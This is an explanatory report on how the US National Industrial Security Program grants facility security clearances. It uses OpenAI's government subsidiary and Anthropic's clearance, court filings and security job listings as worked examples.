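# Facility Security Clearances for AI Developers under the US National Industrial Security Program

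## What a facility clearance is and who runs the system

A facility clearance is the US government's determination that a company may have access to classified information up to a stated level. Despite the name, it applies to an organization rather than a building. Clearances are part of the National Industrial Security Program, the federal system for protecting classified information that private companies hold. The governing text is the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which lawyers cite as 32 CFR Part 117 and contractors often call the NISPOM rule. The term for a facility clearance in Part 117 is "entity eligibility determination". The rule applies to every industrial, educational or commercial body to which an executive agency gives classified information. It therefore covers a shipyard, a university laboratory or an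 AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic once they do classified work for the government.

### Classified information and who creates it

Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three classification levels. Officials may classify information as Confidential if they reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect "exceptionally grave" damage. They must be able to identify or describe the damage. If there is significant doubt about the level, the lower one applies, and if there is significant doubt about the need to classify at all, the information stays unclassified. Clearances use the same levels, so a company with a Secret clearance may receive Secret and Confidential information but not Top Secret. Some material requires further approval in addition to a clearance at the right level. The main example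 is sensitive compartmented information, which is classified intelligence that concerns or derives from intelligence sources, methods or analysis.

Only the government can classify something in the first place. The power belongs to the President, the Vice President, agency heads and others whom the President designates, and officials who hold it by written delegation. The government must also own the information, control it, or have had it produced by or for itself, and the subject must fall under one of eight headings, among them weapons systems, cryptology and "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". (Nuclear weapons information, known as Restricted Data, is a special case, because a statute classifies it without any official's decision.)

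Company staff have a more limited role, called derivative classification. For example, an engineer who paraphrases a Secret report in a new memo must mark the memo Secret. If an employee produces something new and believes it should be classified, Obama's order requires the employee to protect it and promptly send it to the agency with authority over the subject, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

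### Why the government clears companies as well as people

Part 117 is based on the idea that classified information should be as safe with a contractor as it is inside an agency. Background checks on individual employees can't ensure that by themselves, because they don't cover who owns the company, who can overrule its security staff, or how it runs its networks. In *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the notice that introduced the rule, the Department of Defense treats a company as under foreign ownership, control or influence when a foreign interest has the power to direct its management in a way that could lead to unauthorized access or harm classified work. This can be true even if every employee is a trustworthy US citizen.

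Clearing the company also lets the government hold it accountable. A company under the Defense Department's authority signs a security agreement, form DD 441, in which it agrees to follow Part 117 and accept inspections. Either side can end the agreement on 30 days' notice. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the section of Part 117 on clearing companies, requires a prime contractor to hold a clearance at the same level as its subcontractors or higher, even when only the subcontractors will see classified information.

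### From the 1993 order to the 2020 rule

Until the early 1990s, an estimated 21 agencies wrote their own security rules for contractors, according to the Defense Department, and the type of safe a company needed for a given item could vary between contracts. President George H. W. Bush asked the National Security Council in April 1990 to explore a single program, and Executive Order 12829 created one in January 1993. The order told the Secretary of Defense to issue a common manual. The first edition came out in 1995, and the Department updated the manual in 2013 and 2016.

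On December 21, 2020, the Department published the manual as a federal regulation, Part 117. It took effect on February 24, 2021, and companies had six months to comply. The rule mostly moved long-standing requirements into the Code of Federal Regulations and made two substantive changes, according to the law firms Crowell & Moring (*NISPOM, Including Revised Personal Reporting Requirements and Reduced FOCI Mitigation Burden, Codified*, 2020) and Wiley (*DOD Issues Final Rule Codifying the NISPOM*). The first requires cleared employees to report matters such as foreign travel and foreign contacts, under a federal directive known as SEAD 3. The second allows certain US subsidiaries of Australian, British and Canadian companies to receive Top Secret and other specially protected information without a separate "national interest determination."

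The shift from guidance to regulation changed the text's legal status more than it changed what companies had to do. The Department now amends the rules through the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, where it invited public comment on the 2020 version and published an amendment in August 2021. A company's obligation to comply still comes from its contract. The Department says industry must comply "when bound by contract", and each classified contract includes a standard security clause that creates this obligation.

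Agency guidance still supplements the regulation. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles clearances for the Defense Department, had long issued "industrial security letters" that interpreted the manual. According to DCSA's *NISPOM Rule FAQs* (2021), the rule incorporated many of these letters, and the agency was revising and reissuing others. The rule left out some of the manual's guidance, including its material on TEMPEST, the protection of equipment against eavesdropping on the signals it gives off.

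### Who does what

Five cognizant security agencies each have authority over cleared companies in their own field: the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and, since 2015, the Department of Homeland Security. The Defense Department writes and maintains Part 117 but needs the agreement of the other four. The Energy Department controls access to Restricted Data, and the Director of National Intelligence controls access to sensitive compartmented information. A company with an ordinary Top Secret clearance may therefore face another assessment before it gets access to either. To limit duplication, Part 117 bars one agency from repeating the work behind another's final determination if the existing clearance is appropriate to the need.

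Most companies deal mainly with DCSA, which processes facility clearances, inspects the companies that hold them and authorizes their classified computer systems. The Defense Department created it in 2019 by merging its industrial security service with two offices that investigated and judged individuals. DCSA serves 35 other agencies besides the Defense Department and covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the government's classified contracts, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress. Industrial security is a much smaller part of DCSA's work than vetting individuals. It cost about $103 million in fiscal year 2023, when the agency was spending at least $1.2 billion a year on vetting. By 2025 the industrial security figure had risen to $163 million.

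Policy oversight lies elsewhere, with the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), a small part of the National Archives. ISOO issues the directive that tells agencies how to run the program, while Part 117 addresses the companies. Its director takes complaints from contractors and chairs an advisory committee on which officials and industry representatives argue over the rules in public. ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) give a fair idea of the tone. At the March meeting industry members complained of slow approvals and conflicting instructions from different officials, and proposed a modernization effort called "NISP 2.0", which the Defense Department's representative welcomed. (The minutes use the Department's newer name, the Department of War.)

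The government customer is the agency office that awards the contract. It decides whether the work requires classified access and, if the winning company has no clearance, requests one for it, since a company can't apply for itself. An already cleared contractor can also sponsor a subcontractor to which it wants to pass classified work. The customer attaches a contract security specification, form DD 254, which specifies what is classified under that contract and how the contractor must protect it. The customer may also add requirements stricter than those in Part 117.

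The contractor must appoint a senior management official with final responsibility for the security program, a facility security officer to run it, and an insider threat official to watch for risks from the company's own staff. All three need personnel clearances. The government pays to process the facility clearance and investigate employees, but the company pays the running costs, which can be large. The Defense Department estimated that the largest facilities approved to store classified material spent about $4.8 million each on security in 2017.

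The latest official count is "more than 12,500" cleared facilities, a DCSA figure from November 2024 that GAO repeated in April 2026. The exact number for fiscal year 2023 was 12,519. The Defense Department's similar total in 2020 counted headquarters, divisions, subsidiaries and branch offices, so a large contractor can appear many times. The number of separate companies under DCSA must therefore be lower, but neither DCSA nor GAO says by how much. The count also excludes facilities that the Energy Department or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees.

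### What a facility clearance does not include

A personnel clearance is the corresponding determination about an individual, and a company's clearance does not confer one on its staff. To read a classified document at a cleared company, an employee needs a personnel clearance at the document's level or higher, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know. An employee has a need-to-know when an authorized holder of the document judges that the employee's work requires it. DCSA's *FAQs* for facility security officers likewise state that only people with both the clearance and the need-to-know may have access. A cleared company with thousands of employees might therefore have only a few dozen with access to classified material. Part 117 also leaves agencies free to give a chosen individual access outside the program, so a researcher might advise an intelligence agency on classified matters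 while working for a company that has no clearance.

Outsiders have a particular reason to confuse facility clearances with personnel clearances. A company may not use its facility clearance for advertising or promotion, but it may advertise jobs that require a personnel clearance. These job advertisements are among the few public signs of cleared work. They suggest that a company has or expects classified work, but don't show whether the company itself has a clearance, or at what level.

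To keep classified material on its own premises, a cleared company needs separate approval from the cognizant security agency for how it will safeguard the material. In 2017, 3,658 of more than 12,000 cleared facilities, roughly three in ten, had this approval. The others are called "non-possessing" facilities, and their employees see classified information at government sites or at another contractor's facility. The senior management official is responsible for security at these facilities too.

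A contractor's computer systems need their own authorization, and announcements about AI can mislead on this point. Each cognizant security agency appoints officials who must assess a contractor's system before it may process classified information. At the March 2026 committee meeting, William Vaughn of DCSA said the program had about 4,550 active classified systems and that authorizing one took 64 days on average. Some newer arrangements let one organization work on another's system. Under a pilot program that Congress created in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, small contractors and universities can do Secret and Top Secret work on a service provider's infrastructure without building their own. DCSA assesses such a service only after several other defense offices have approved their parts of it.

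If an AI developer announces that its model is available on a cloud service authorized for Secret data, the announcement alone does not show whether the developer needs a facility clearance. The authorization belongs to the cloud service, which another company may own and operate. The developer's own need for a clearance depends on whether its employees have access to classified information, which Part 117 defines as "the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information". Engineers who maintain the model inside that cloud, where they could see what users type, would need clearances and a cleared employer. A developer that hands over the model and never touches the running system might not need a facility clearance.

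Export control is a separate body of law that governs whether a company may share a technology with foreigners, and a facility clearance does not include an export license. The main rules for military technology are the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover much unclassified material, such as blueprints, manuals and software for items on the US Munitions List. Under the ITAR definitions that Part 117 adopts, training a foreign person to use a listed item counts as a defense service even if the training takes place in the United States. A company with no clearance can therefore break export law by sharing unclassified files.

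## How a company gets cleared: OpenAI's government subsidiary

In June 2025 the Defense Department announced a prototype agreement, valued at $200 million, with OpenAI Public Sector LLC, OpenAI's subsidiary for government work. The government clears each legal entity separately, so a clearance for either the LLC or its parent would not extend to the other.

The LLC agreed to develop "prototype frontier AI capabilities" for both warfighting and office work, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a contract database entry that reproduces the Pentagon's announcement. The Department committed only $1,999,998 at signing. At the end of March 2026, the entry still showed about $2 million committed, and the end date had moved to June 2027. GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* lists OpenAI's intended uses as analyzing acquisition data, cyber defense, health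 care for service members and administrative work. Much of that could run on unclassified systems. The warfighting work might need classified ones, but neither the announcement nor the database entry mentions classified access. The award therefore doesn't establish that the LLC has a clearance, only that the LLC is the company that would need one.

### The sponsor and the need for access

A company can't apply for its own clearance, so a sponsor has to start the process by showing that the work requires access to classified information. For the June 2025 award, the natural sponsor would be the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which ran the contract. A cleared defense company could also sponsor OpenAI as a subcontractor.

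The award was an "other transaction agreement", a flexible contract type that falls outside the ordinary procurement regulations, but the clearance rules still apply. The current governing section, eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, allows sponsorship at any point in the "contracting or agreement life cycle", including the bidding stage if bidders need to see classified material. When the solicitation is unclassified, companies can often bid without a clearance, but they can't start the classified work until they have one.

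DCSA reviews the sponsor's claim that access is necessary and can reject the request. *Roadmap to Getting a Facility Clearance/FCL Sponsorship* (Mallow, 2022), a DCSA briefing for businesses, lists the agency's top five reasons for rejection. *Getting a Facility Clearance* (Jones, July 2026), a guide on the job board ClearedJobs.Net, summarizes them. Two of the reasons are that the request shows no obvious need for classified access and that it asks for access before an award when the solicitation has no classified requirement. The other three are paperwork errors, such as an incorrect DD 254 or a request that contradicts it.

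DCSA also drops cases where the contract requires only background checks, such as those needed to enter a base or use a government network. An AI developer whose engineers maintain an unclassified chatbot for the Army may have to put them all through government vetting and still not qualify for a facility clearance.

Finding a willing sponsor can be difficult. MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025), a government-funded study of how security rules slow defense contracting, found that agencies are often unwilling to sponsor companies or don't understand how. They also rarely issue a DD 254 while companies are still preparing bids, so a newcomer may not learn what access the work requires until late. These findings reflect industry's account of the problem. MITRE reports a sample of 6,734 companies, but it spoke to only 105 organizations and reached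 that total by counting the clients and members of 35 of them.

The choice of customer affects which agency handles the case. Breaking Defense reported in *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* that OpenAI already worked with the Energy Department's national laboratories, including Los Alamos. Classified work there would come under the Energy Department, whose 2024 order, *Safeguards and Security Program Management Operations*, covers facility clearances and foreign ownership. The department also has its own version of the DD 254.

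### The eligibility tests

Paragraph (c) of § 117.9 sets nine conditions that a company must meet to get and keep a clearance. For example, the company must exist under US, state, territorial or recognized tribal law, and it must be located in the United States or its territories. So a US lab's research company in London could not hold a clearance, even if it employed many Americans.

The company must also appoint three security officials, who need personnel clearances and must not be barred from government contracts. It needs enough cleared employees to run its security program.

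The remaining conditions leave a lot to the government's judgment. The company must need access for a legitimate government purpose, and that access must be consistent with national security. It must have "a record of integrity and lawful conduct in its business dealings". It must not be under so much foreign ownership, control or influence that clearing it would be against the national interest, and it must not pose an "unacceptable risk". Under the last condition, it must meet any other requirement in law, regulation or government policy. None of the nine conditions covers how good the company is at the work, which is for the customer to judge.

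### Forms, deadlines and returned packages

Once DCSA accepts the sponsor's request, it sends the company a welcome email. According to Jones, who draws on DCSA's pages, the company has 20 days from that email to submit its forms and governance documents, and 45 days from it to submit fingerprints and investigation requests for the managers who need personnel clearances. Both periods include weekends and holidays. DCSA reviews the forms and governance documents before it lets the company file the investigation requests, so a slow review can use up much of the 45 days.

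The package includes the security agreement (DD 441), the foreign ownership questionnaire (SF 328), a list of key management personnel and a chart of who owns the company. The company also needs a CAGE code, a five-character identifier for government suppliers. HigherGov lists one for OpenAI Public Sector, 0YC30, but suppliers need these codes for unclassified work too, so having one doesn't show whether the company has a clearance.

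Most packages go back at least once. Jones cites a December 2025 DCSA newsletter in which the agency put its intake at roughly 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and said it returned 67 percent because something was missing or incomplete. The newsletter named three main causes:

- ownership charts that don't trace control up to the ultimate parent (many companies send a staff organization chart by mistake)
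- vague answers on the SF 328, especially about foreign contracts
- lists of key managers that contradict the company's own governance documents

Preparing the ownership chart alone could take some work for an AI developer with several rounds of outside investment. OpenAI's chart would also have to show how a nonprofit foundation controls the operating business.

DCSA had already tried to reduce the rework in March 2023, when its *Updated Sponsorship and Facility Clearance Package Submission Procedures* (2023) took effect and tightened the rules on resubmission. According to Jones, company packages were then going through an average of 2.5 rounds with a 70 percent rejection rate, against a target of 1.1 rounds and 15 percent. Under the new procedures, DCSA discontinues a company's package if the company resubmits it with the same defects, but the sponsorship remains valid and the company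 can start again. The 67 percent figure from 2025 isn't necessarily an improvement on the 70 percent, because it covers sponsors' packages as well as companies' and counts returns instead of rejections.

### Clearing or excluding the managers

Key management personnel include anyone with a majority stake in the company and anyone with direct or indirect authority to influence its management or classified work, even if they never come into the office. An investor with a veto on the board could qualify, as could an executive at the parent company who directs the subsidiary.

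DCSA decides whether each person on the list, other than the three security officials, needs a clearance or whether the company may formally exclude them from classified information. To exclude someone, the company's board must pass a resolution in wording that Part 117 prescribes. An excluded director stays on the board and can vote on budgets or hiring, but can't see classified material or be briefed on it.

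A company that already has a clearance can also exclude someone temporarily under paragraph (g). If a new chief executive becomes senior management official before getting a personnel clearance, the board can exclude that person as long as another employee, cleared to the company's level, can carry out the security duties in the meantime. The security officer and insider threat official can't be excluded this way, because a cleared person must always fill those two posts.

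The managers' own clearances can take longer than the paperwork. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site that covers the clearance system, reported from a 2026 meeting of the program's advisory committee that an initial Top Secret clearance for someone in industry was taking 243 days from start to finish, and an initial Secret clearance 197 days. More than half of each total was spent on adjudication, when officials decide the case after the investigation ends.

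At that pace, a company whose managers had never held clearances would wait about eight months for a final Top Secret determination, even if its paperwork was perfect. A company can shorten the wait by choosing managers who already hold clearances, though anyone whose clearance lapsed more than 24 months ago has to start again with a new questionnaire. A frontier lab therefore has a practical reason to put government work in a subsidiary, since it can appoint former officials to lead the subsidiary without replacing its own executives.

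Paragraph (e) lets a company put forward other employees for vetting at the same time if they need access to prepare a bid or negotiate a contract. A delay in vetting one of them doesn't hold up the company's clearance unless that person is also one of the three security officials. They can't see classified information until both they and the company have been approved.

### Interim and final clearances

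DCSA may grant an interim clearance while the full investigations continue. Section 117.9 leaves this to the agency's "sole discretion" and sets no criteria. Jones found three criteria in DCSA's 2021 handbook: no unresolved foreign ownership problem, key managers with at least interim clearances at the required level, and a completed orientation meeting. An interim clearance carries extra limits on access, and DCSA will withdraw it if the company can't or won't finish the process.

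A final clearance has no expiry date. It lasts until the government or the company ends it, or the government revokes it.

DCSA doesn't publish an average time for the whole process. In an FAQ answer quoted by Jones, it says it is "unable to provide a timeline due to many variables". It issued 1,132 facility clearances in fiscal year 2025 and had 247 cases pending, down from 482 two reports earlier, but a particular company can't work out its own wait from these figures. The largest variable is probably foreign ownership.

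### Foreign ownership, control or influence

The review starts with the SF 328, on which a company discloses its foreign shareholders, directors, lenders, revenue and contracts. MITRE reported that companies need months to complete the form and keep it current. At the advisory committee's March 2026 meeting, industry member Jane Dinkel asked DCSA to narrow question 11, which covers any agreement with a foreign person, according to minutes published by ISOO. She said the question forced companies to spend months collecting details of irrelevant commercial deals. An AI developer that sells subscriptions and computing services worldwide could have very many of these agreements.

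DCSA then checks the company for foreign ownership, control or influence. Under the definition in DCSA's *Entity Vetting, Facility Clearances & FOCI*, a foreign interest's power over the company can be direct or indirect, and it counts even if it has never been used. An investor's rights therefore matter as well as the size of its stake. SoftBank, for example, is a Japanese company and a major investor in OpenAI. Whether its stake would cause a problem depends on which decisions it can block, whom it can appoint and what information it can get. If DCSA finds foreign ownership, control or influence, the company is ineligible for a clearance until it has a remedy that satisfies the agency.

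The remedies get stricter as foreign power increases:

- **Board resolution.** This is usually enough if the foreign investor has no right to a seat on the board. The board formally acknowledges the foreign interest and resolves to keep it away from classified information.
- **Security control agreement.** This is for a foreign investor that has the right to a board seat but doesn't effectively control the company. Cleared US citizens with no other ties to the company join the board as outside directors and help oversee security.
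- **Special security agreement.** This is for a company that a foreign owner does effectively control. The owner keeps a voice in the business, but outside directors and a security committee stand between it and the classified work. Access to Top Secret and other specially protected information may need further review.
- **Proxy agreement or voting trust.** The foreign owner hands its voting rights to cleared US citizens whom the government has approved, and keeps little more than the financial benefits of ownership.

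Under the stricter remedies, the company also needs supporting plans. DCSA slides from 2023 describe an electronic communications plan, which lets the company monitor its contacts with foreign affiliates, and a facility location plan, which keeps its offices adequately separated from theirs. Another plan protects export-controlled technology from foreign nationals. MITRE found that the review and remedy together commonly take 40 weeks or more, which is about as long as a manager's Top Secret clearance takes, or longer.

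The Defense Department published a proposed rule on May 7, 2026 that would extend this kind of review to unclassified contracts, including those held by companies with no classified work, according to ISI Defense's *FOCI Requirements Expand to Non-Classified Contractors* (2026). The underlying statute applies to contracts above $5 million and exempts many commercial products. MITRE found disagreement about how to apply that threshold, so it isn't obvious how the rule would treat a prototype agreement nominally worth $200 million with $2 million in committed funds.

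### Parent and subsidiary

Under paragraph (j) of § 117.9, DCSA processes a parent and its subsidiary separately. If DCSA determines that the parent needs a clearance too, the parent's must be at the same level as the subsidiary's or higher. The paragraph doesn't say how DCSA should decide whether the parent needs one. The manual that Part 117 replaced had a clearer default, under which the parent generally needed a clearance unless the security agency chose to have it excluded.

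Excluding a parent company works much like excluding a director. The parent's board resolves that the parent and its officers will not have access to the classified information the subsidiary holds, and the subsidiary's board acknowledges this. The arrangement is credible only if the parent's own staff can do the work without seeing classified material, and if they can't, the parent needs a clearance.

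A company has no such choice if it uses a branch or an internal division. Under paragraph (i), a company's home office must hold a clearance at the highest level that any of its sites holds. If OpenAI did Top Secret work through a Washington branch of its main company, the main company would need a Top Secret clearance. Breaking Defense described "OpenAI for Government", the name OpenAI announced alongside the award, as an initiative rather than a formal business unit. An initiative isn't a legal entity, so it can't hold a clearance as an LLC can.

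The law firm Cooley notes in Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics* that some companies set up subsidiaries only for US government business and design them around the security requirements from the start. This would likely benefit a frontier lab considerably. If DCSA accepts the exclusion, the parent's chief executive and directors may not need personnel clearances. The reporting duties and inspections that come with a clearance fall mainly on the subsidiary, and the parent can go on employing foreign researchers as usual.

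A subsidiary doesn't exempt the group from the foreign ownership review, because DCSA traces control up to the ultimate parent. It also creates a staffing problem that matters more for AI than for most products. The people who trained a model usually understand it best, and they probably work for the parent. If the parent is excluded, they can't see classified material while they work for it. The lab would have to move some of them to the subsidiary or seek a clearance for the parent. The structure works best when the parent can hand over a finished model and the subsidiary's staff can adapt and maintain it.

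Under paragraph (k), a joint venture can hold a clearance only if it is a legal entity such as a corporation or an LLC. OpenAI's partnership with the defense company Anduril, announced in December 2024 to improve defenses against drones, would not qualify if it exists only as a contract. Each company whose staff needed classified access would then need its own clearance.

### Limited clearances

Sometimes an agency wants a company's help with one classified problem and has no reason to give it general access. Paragraph (m) allows a limited clearance for "a single, narrowly defined contract, agreement, or circumstance". Only a government agency can sponsor one, and the agency must describe a compelling need, explain why the clearance should be limited and formally accept the risk.

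The company must still meet the other eligibility requirements, so this isn't a way around clearing its managers. The limits on access apply to all its employees, whatever their citizenship, and DCSA ends the clearance when the need ends. (Part 117 has a separate kind of limited clearance for companies with unresolved foreign ownership.)

A limited clearance might suit a lab that an agency wants to involve in a single classified evaluation of a model. DCSA confirms a limited clearance only to the agency that requested it, so others, including other government customers, might not know the lab has one.

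### Rooms for classified material

A company needs separate approval to keep classified material on its premises. To get it, the company must have a government requirement to store the material and a way of protecting it that satisfies the security agency. Since January 2026, contractors have been able to approve their own "open storage" areas, secure rooms where classified material can be kept outside a safe, as long as they follow DCSA's procedures.

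Rooms for sensitive compartmented information are harder to get. They must meet the intelligence community's ICD 705 standards for construction and security, and an intelligence official has to accredit them. At the March 2026 committee meeting, industry member Christopher Stolkey said accreditation was taking 12 to 18 months. MITRE found that agencies don't consistently accept each other's accreditations or let companies share rooms, so some contractors build a second room when they already have a suitable one. It recommended a department-wide registry of accredited space and more government-hosted rooms that several companies could use.

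### What is public about OpenAI's status

The best public evidence about OpenAI is a job advertisement, *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO*, for a San Francisco security officer in a program that also covers Washington. The initials refer to security officers for sensitive compartmented information and for special access programs, which are classified projects with extra restrictions. Candidates need an active Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information, and expert knowledge of Part 117. The duties include helping to build, accredit and support classified facilities, and supporting federal inspections. OpenAI connects the job to "OpenAI Public Sector projects".

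OpenAI probably has cleared facilities or is well on the way to having them. A company wouldn't normally hire someone to support inspections and secure communications equipment for unclassified work. The advertisement could also mean that an application is in progress, because a company has to appoint security staff before it can get a clearance. It doesn't name the OpenAI company that would hold the clearance. OpenAI's separate February 2026 agreement with the Defense Department covers classified networks, which makes a clearance somewhere in the group more likely.

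Neither the award record nor the advertisement states whether OpenAI Public Sector LLC has a facility clearance, at what level, or who sponsored it. They also don't state whether the parent has its own clearance or has been excluded. The listed addresses don't settle this either. HigherGov gives the place of performance for the June 2025 agreement as Las Vegas, but the Pentagon's announcement in the same entry places the work mainly in the Washington area and lists the company in San Francisco.

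## The people answerable for security: Anthropic's clearance program

OpenAI's clearance status can only be inferred, but Anthropic's is on the public record. In August 2026, a federal judge ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Defense Department listed as an undisputed fact that DCSA had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month vetting process (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The judge didn't date the grant but placed it before February 27, 2026, when the government broke with the company, so the vetting must have started by about August 2024.

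Anthropic PBC, which develops the Claude models, is the plaintiff and apparently holds the clearance. The people there who answer for classified information seem to work for the same company that trains the models. OpenAI, by contrast, has a government subsidiary, where separate managers could hold the security posts.

### The three posts

eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* sets the same entry conditions for the senior management official, the facility security officer and the insider threat official. Each must be a US citizen, apart from narrow exceptions for limited clearances, with a personnel clearance at the level of the company's own. At Anthropic that means Top Secret. The company must designate them in writing and include them on its list of key management personnel. One employee can hold more than one of the posts, which suits small contractors.

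The rule doesn't tie the post of **senior management official** to a job title, but the duties fit only someone at or near the top of the company. The official appoints the other two, must stay "fully informed" of the classified work, and must consider classified threat reports when making decisions. A chief executive who takes the post can delegate the daily work but not accountability for it. Of the three, only this official's role under the rule clearly carries authority over other managers.

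The **facility security officer** supervises and directs the measures that protect classified information. The officer processes clearance applications, records who has access to what, trains cleared staff and receives their reports about matters such as foreign travel. The officer must be an employee. *FSO Requirements for a Cleared Contractor* (Jones, July 2026) explains that a company can't buy the service from an outside firm. A consultant can hold the post only because Part 117 treats consultants as employees for this purpose.

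The officer's authority covers security measures, but the rule doesn't cover what happens when another manager objects to one. If a vice president wants to put an uncleared engineer on a classified project, the security officer must refuse, because the engineer can't lawfully have access. But § 117.7 gives the officer no power to overrule or discipline a more senior colleague, so if the vice president persists, the officer would need the senior management official's support.

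The **insider threat official** sets up and runs the insider threat program. If someone else is the security officer, the official must make that person "an integral member" of the program. A corporate group can appoint one official for all its cleared companies, but each company must make the appointment separately. The official must also give the security agency a plan for running the program across the group. The official has no explicit power to suspend or dismiss anyone, so those decisions stay with ordinary management.

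A company that processes classified information on a computer system at its own site needs a fourth person, an information system security manager. This manager must be eligible for access to the most highly classified information on the system and have enough technical skill to oversee the system.

### Self-inspection, certification and training

A cleared company must formally inspect itself at least once a year. The inspection covers its classified work and computer systems, its insider threat program and its overall security. If employees produce new documents from classified sources, the company must also check how they classified a sample of those documents. It must write a report on what it found and how it dealt with each problem, and keep the report until DCSA completes its next review.

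The security officer writes the report, according to Jones, but the senior management official must certify in writing each year that the inspection took place, that the company took appropriate corrective action, and that management "fully supports" the security program. The official must also certify that someone has briefed the other key management personnel on the results. At Anthropic, those personnel would probably include board members.

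The signature makes it hard for an executive to claim ignorance after a security failure. It's much weaker evidence that the program works, since the person who runs the program also reports on it, and the executive who signs has an interest in a favorable result. DCSA can compare the report with its own inspectors' findings.

A new security officer has six months to complete the required training. For a company that stores classified material, DCSA's curriculum has 14 courses totaling 38.5 hours, with a pass mark of 75 percent. For a company that doesn't, it has 10 courses totaling 26.5 hours. Other cleared employees get an initial briefing, refresher training every 12 months and a debriefing when their access ends. They must also take insider threat training before they get access and again each year. Anyone who classifies new documents from existing sources must retrain at least every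 two years, or the company must suspend their authority to classify documents this way.

Companies often fall short on these basics. Jones cites GAO figures showing that DCSA listed 1,032 security weaknesses across the industry as open in late September 2025. Of these, 231 concerned procedures, a category that includes the work of the security officials and the insider threat program, and another 204 concerned training and briefings.

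### What the insider threat program collects

Under § 117.7, the program must "gather, integrate, and report relevant and available information" about potential or actual insider threats. Integration matters because an unusual download, an unreported trip, or a dispute with a manager might be routine on its own, but an investigator who sees all three together may want to ask questions.

The rule refers companies to a national policy and minimum standards rather than listing warning signs. The policy and standards followed Executive Order 13587, which President Obama signed in 2011 after the WikiLeaks disclosures. The 2012 presidential memorandum that issued the standards calls for monitoring employees' use of classified networks, giving them awareness training, and protecting their privacy and civil liberties. eCFR's *§ 2004.24 Insider threat program* makes the cognizant security agencies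 responsible for checking that companies' programs follow the standards.

The duty in section 117.7 covers "available" information, so relevant records that a company collects for its own reasons can fall within the program. The section doesn't require a company to monitor unclassified laptops or office chat. If federal investigators ask for the security, cybersecurity and personnel records of an employee under investigation, the company must provide them.

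Anthropic has a company-wide team that collects this kind of information. The *Insider Risk Investigator* listing on its careers site describes work with security logs, tools that detect data leaving the company, and software that flags unusual user behavior. The investigator also interviews employees and works with the legal, personnel and IT departments. The team was still hiring in August 2026, for Boston, New York and Washington.

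The careers-site listing doesn't mention classified information or Part 117. The team's stated purpose is to protect the company's people, data and infrastructure, which an AI developer would have good reason to do even without government work. How the team relates to Anthropic's official insider threat program isn't public, but the two would be hard to keep separate. If the team found that a cleared engineer had copied unclassified model code to a private account, the insider threat official would probably have to treat that as relevant. So a lab that set up monitoring to protect its trade secrets can end up reporting to the government about its staff.

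### Why job advertisements are the main evidence

Section 117.9(a)(9) bars a lab from using its clearance in advertising, so it can't put "Top Secret cleared" on its sales page. An exception for cleared jobs, however, lets it publish a job description that reveals a good deal about its classified work. Section 117.9 also requires security agencies to keep a record of the clearances they grant, but does not require them to publish it.

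Anthropic's *Solutions Architect, National Security* (2026) is a typical permitted advertisement. Posted on February 20, a week before the government's break with the company, it sought someone with an active Top Secret clearance and access to sensitive compartmented information to help national security customers adopt Claude. The listing doesn't mention a facility clearance.

Advertisements for security staff are more revealing, because it's difficult to describe such a job without mentioning the facility clearance. But they are still recruitment material, and a company may never fill a job it advertises, or may hire someone whose work turns out differently. Several of Anthropic's listings survive as copies on job boards.

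That restriction doesn't apply to court papers, since a legal argument isn't an advertisement. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in March, cited the clearance as evidence that the government had trusted the company, and stated that the Defense Department was still maintaining it along with "numerous" personnel clearances. The complaint is thus better evidence than the listings that the clearance exists, though the listings are the main source on who runs the program.

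### What Anthropic advertised for

The earliest listing, from about late November 2024, was for a facility security officer at Anthropic. The officer would support the National Industrial Security Program and the company's efforts to test its models with government agencies for national security risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Such testing can require access to classified information about weapons. Earlier that year, according to the complaint, Anthropic had become the first frontier lab to evaluate a model with the Energy Department in a Top Secret setting.

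The job covered almost every part of a clearance program. The officer would manage personnel clearances, contract security specifications, classified documents and couriers. The officer would also oversee self-inspections, investigate violations, and help design rooms for sensitive compartmented information. Candidates needed 20 to 25 years' experience in cybersecurity or government security, including at least five in a similar post. They also had to agree to random drug tests and a polygraph covering both counterintelligence and their private lives. The salary range was $340,000 to $400,000.

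Another version, Anthropic's *Facility Security Officer (FSO)*, asked for ten or more years of directly relevant experience, listed experience in setting up new classified programs as an advantage, and offered $220,000 to $340,000. The pay is high in both versions. Jones notes that there is no federal wage figure for security officers, and that the closest category, compliance officers, had a median of $80,730 in May 2025. The gap may reflect pay at AI companies as much as the rank of the post.

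DCSA's vetting must have begun before the November 2024 listing appeared, even though a company has to appoint a security officer as part of the process. Someone may already have held the post temporarily, or the 18 months may have included steps that came before the appointment.

In early 2025 Anthropic also advertised for a more senior manager, a *Head of Public Sector Security*. This person would "build and lead" a team covering physical security, personnel security and classified programs, and guide the "facility clearance process". That wording suggests Anthropic didn't yet have its final clearance, although the duty could include later changes to an existing one.

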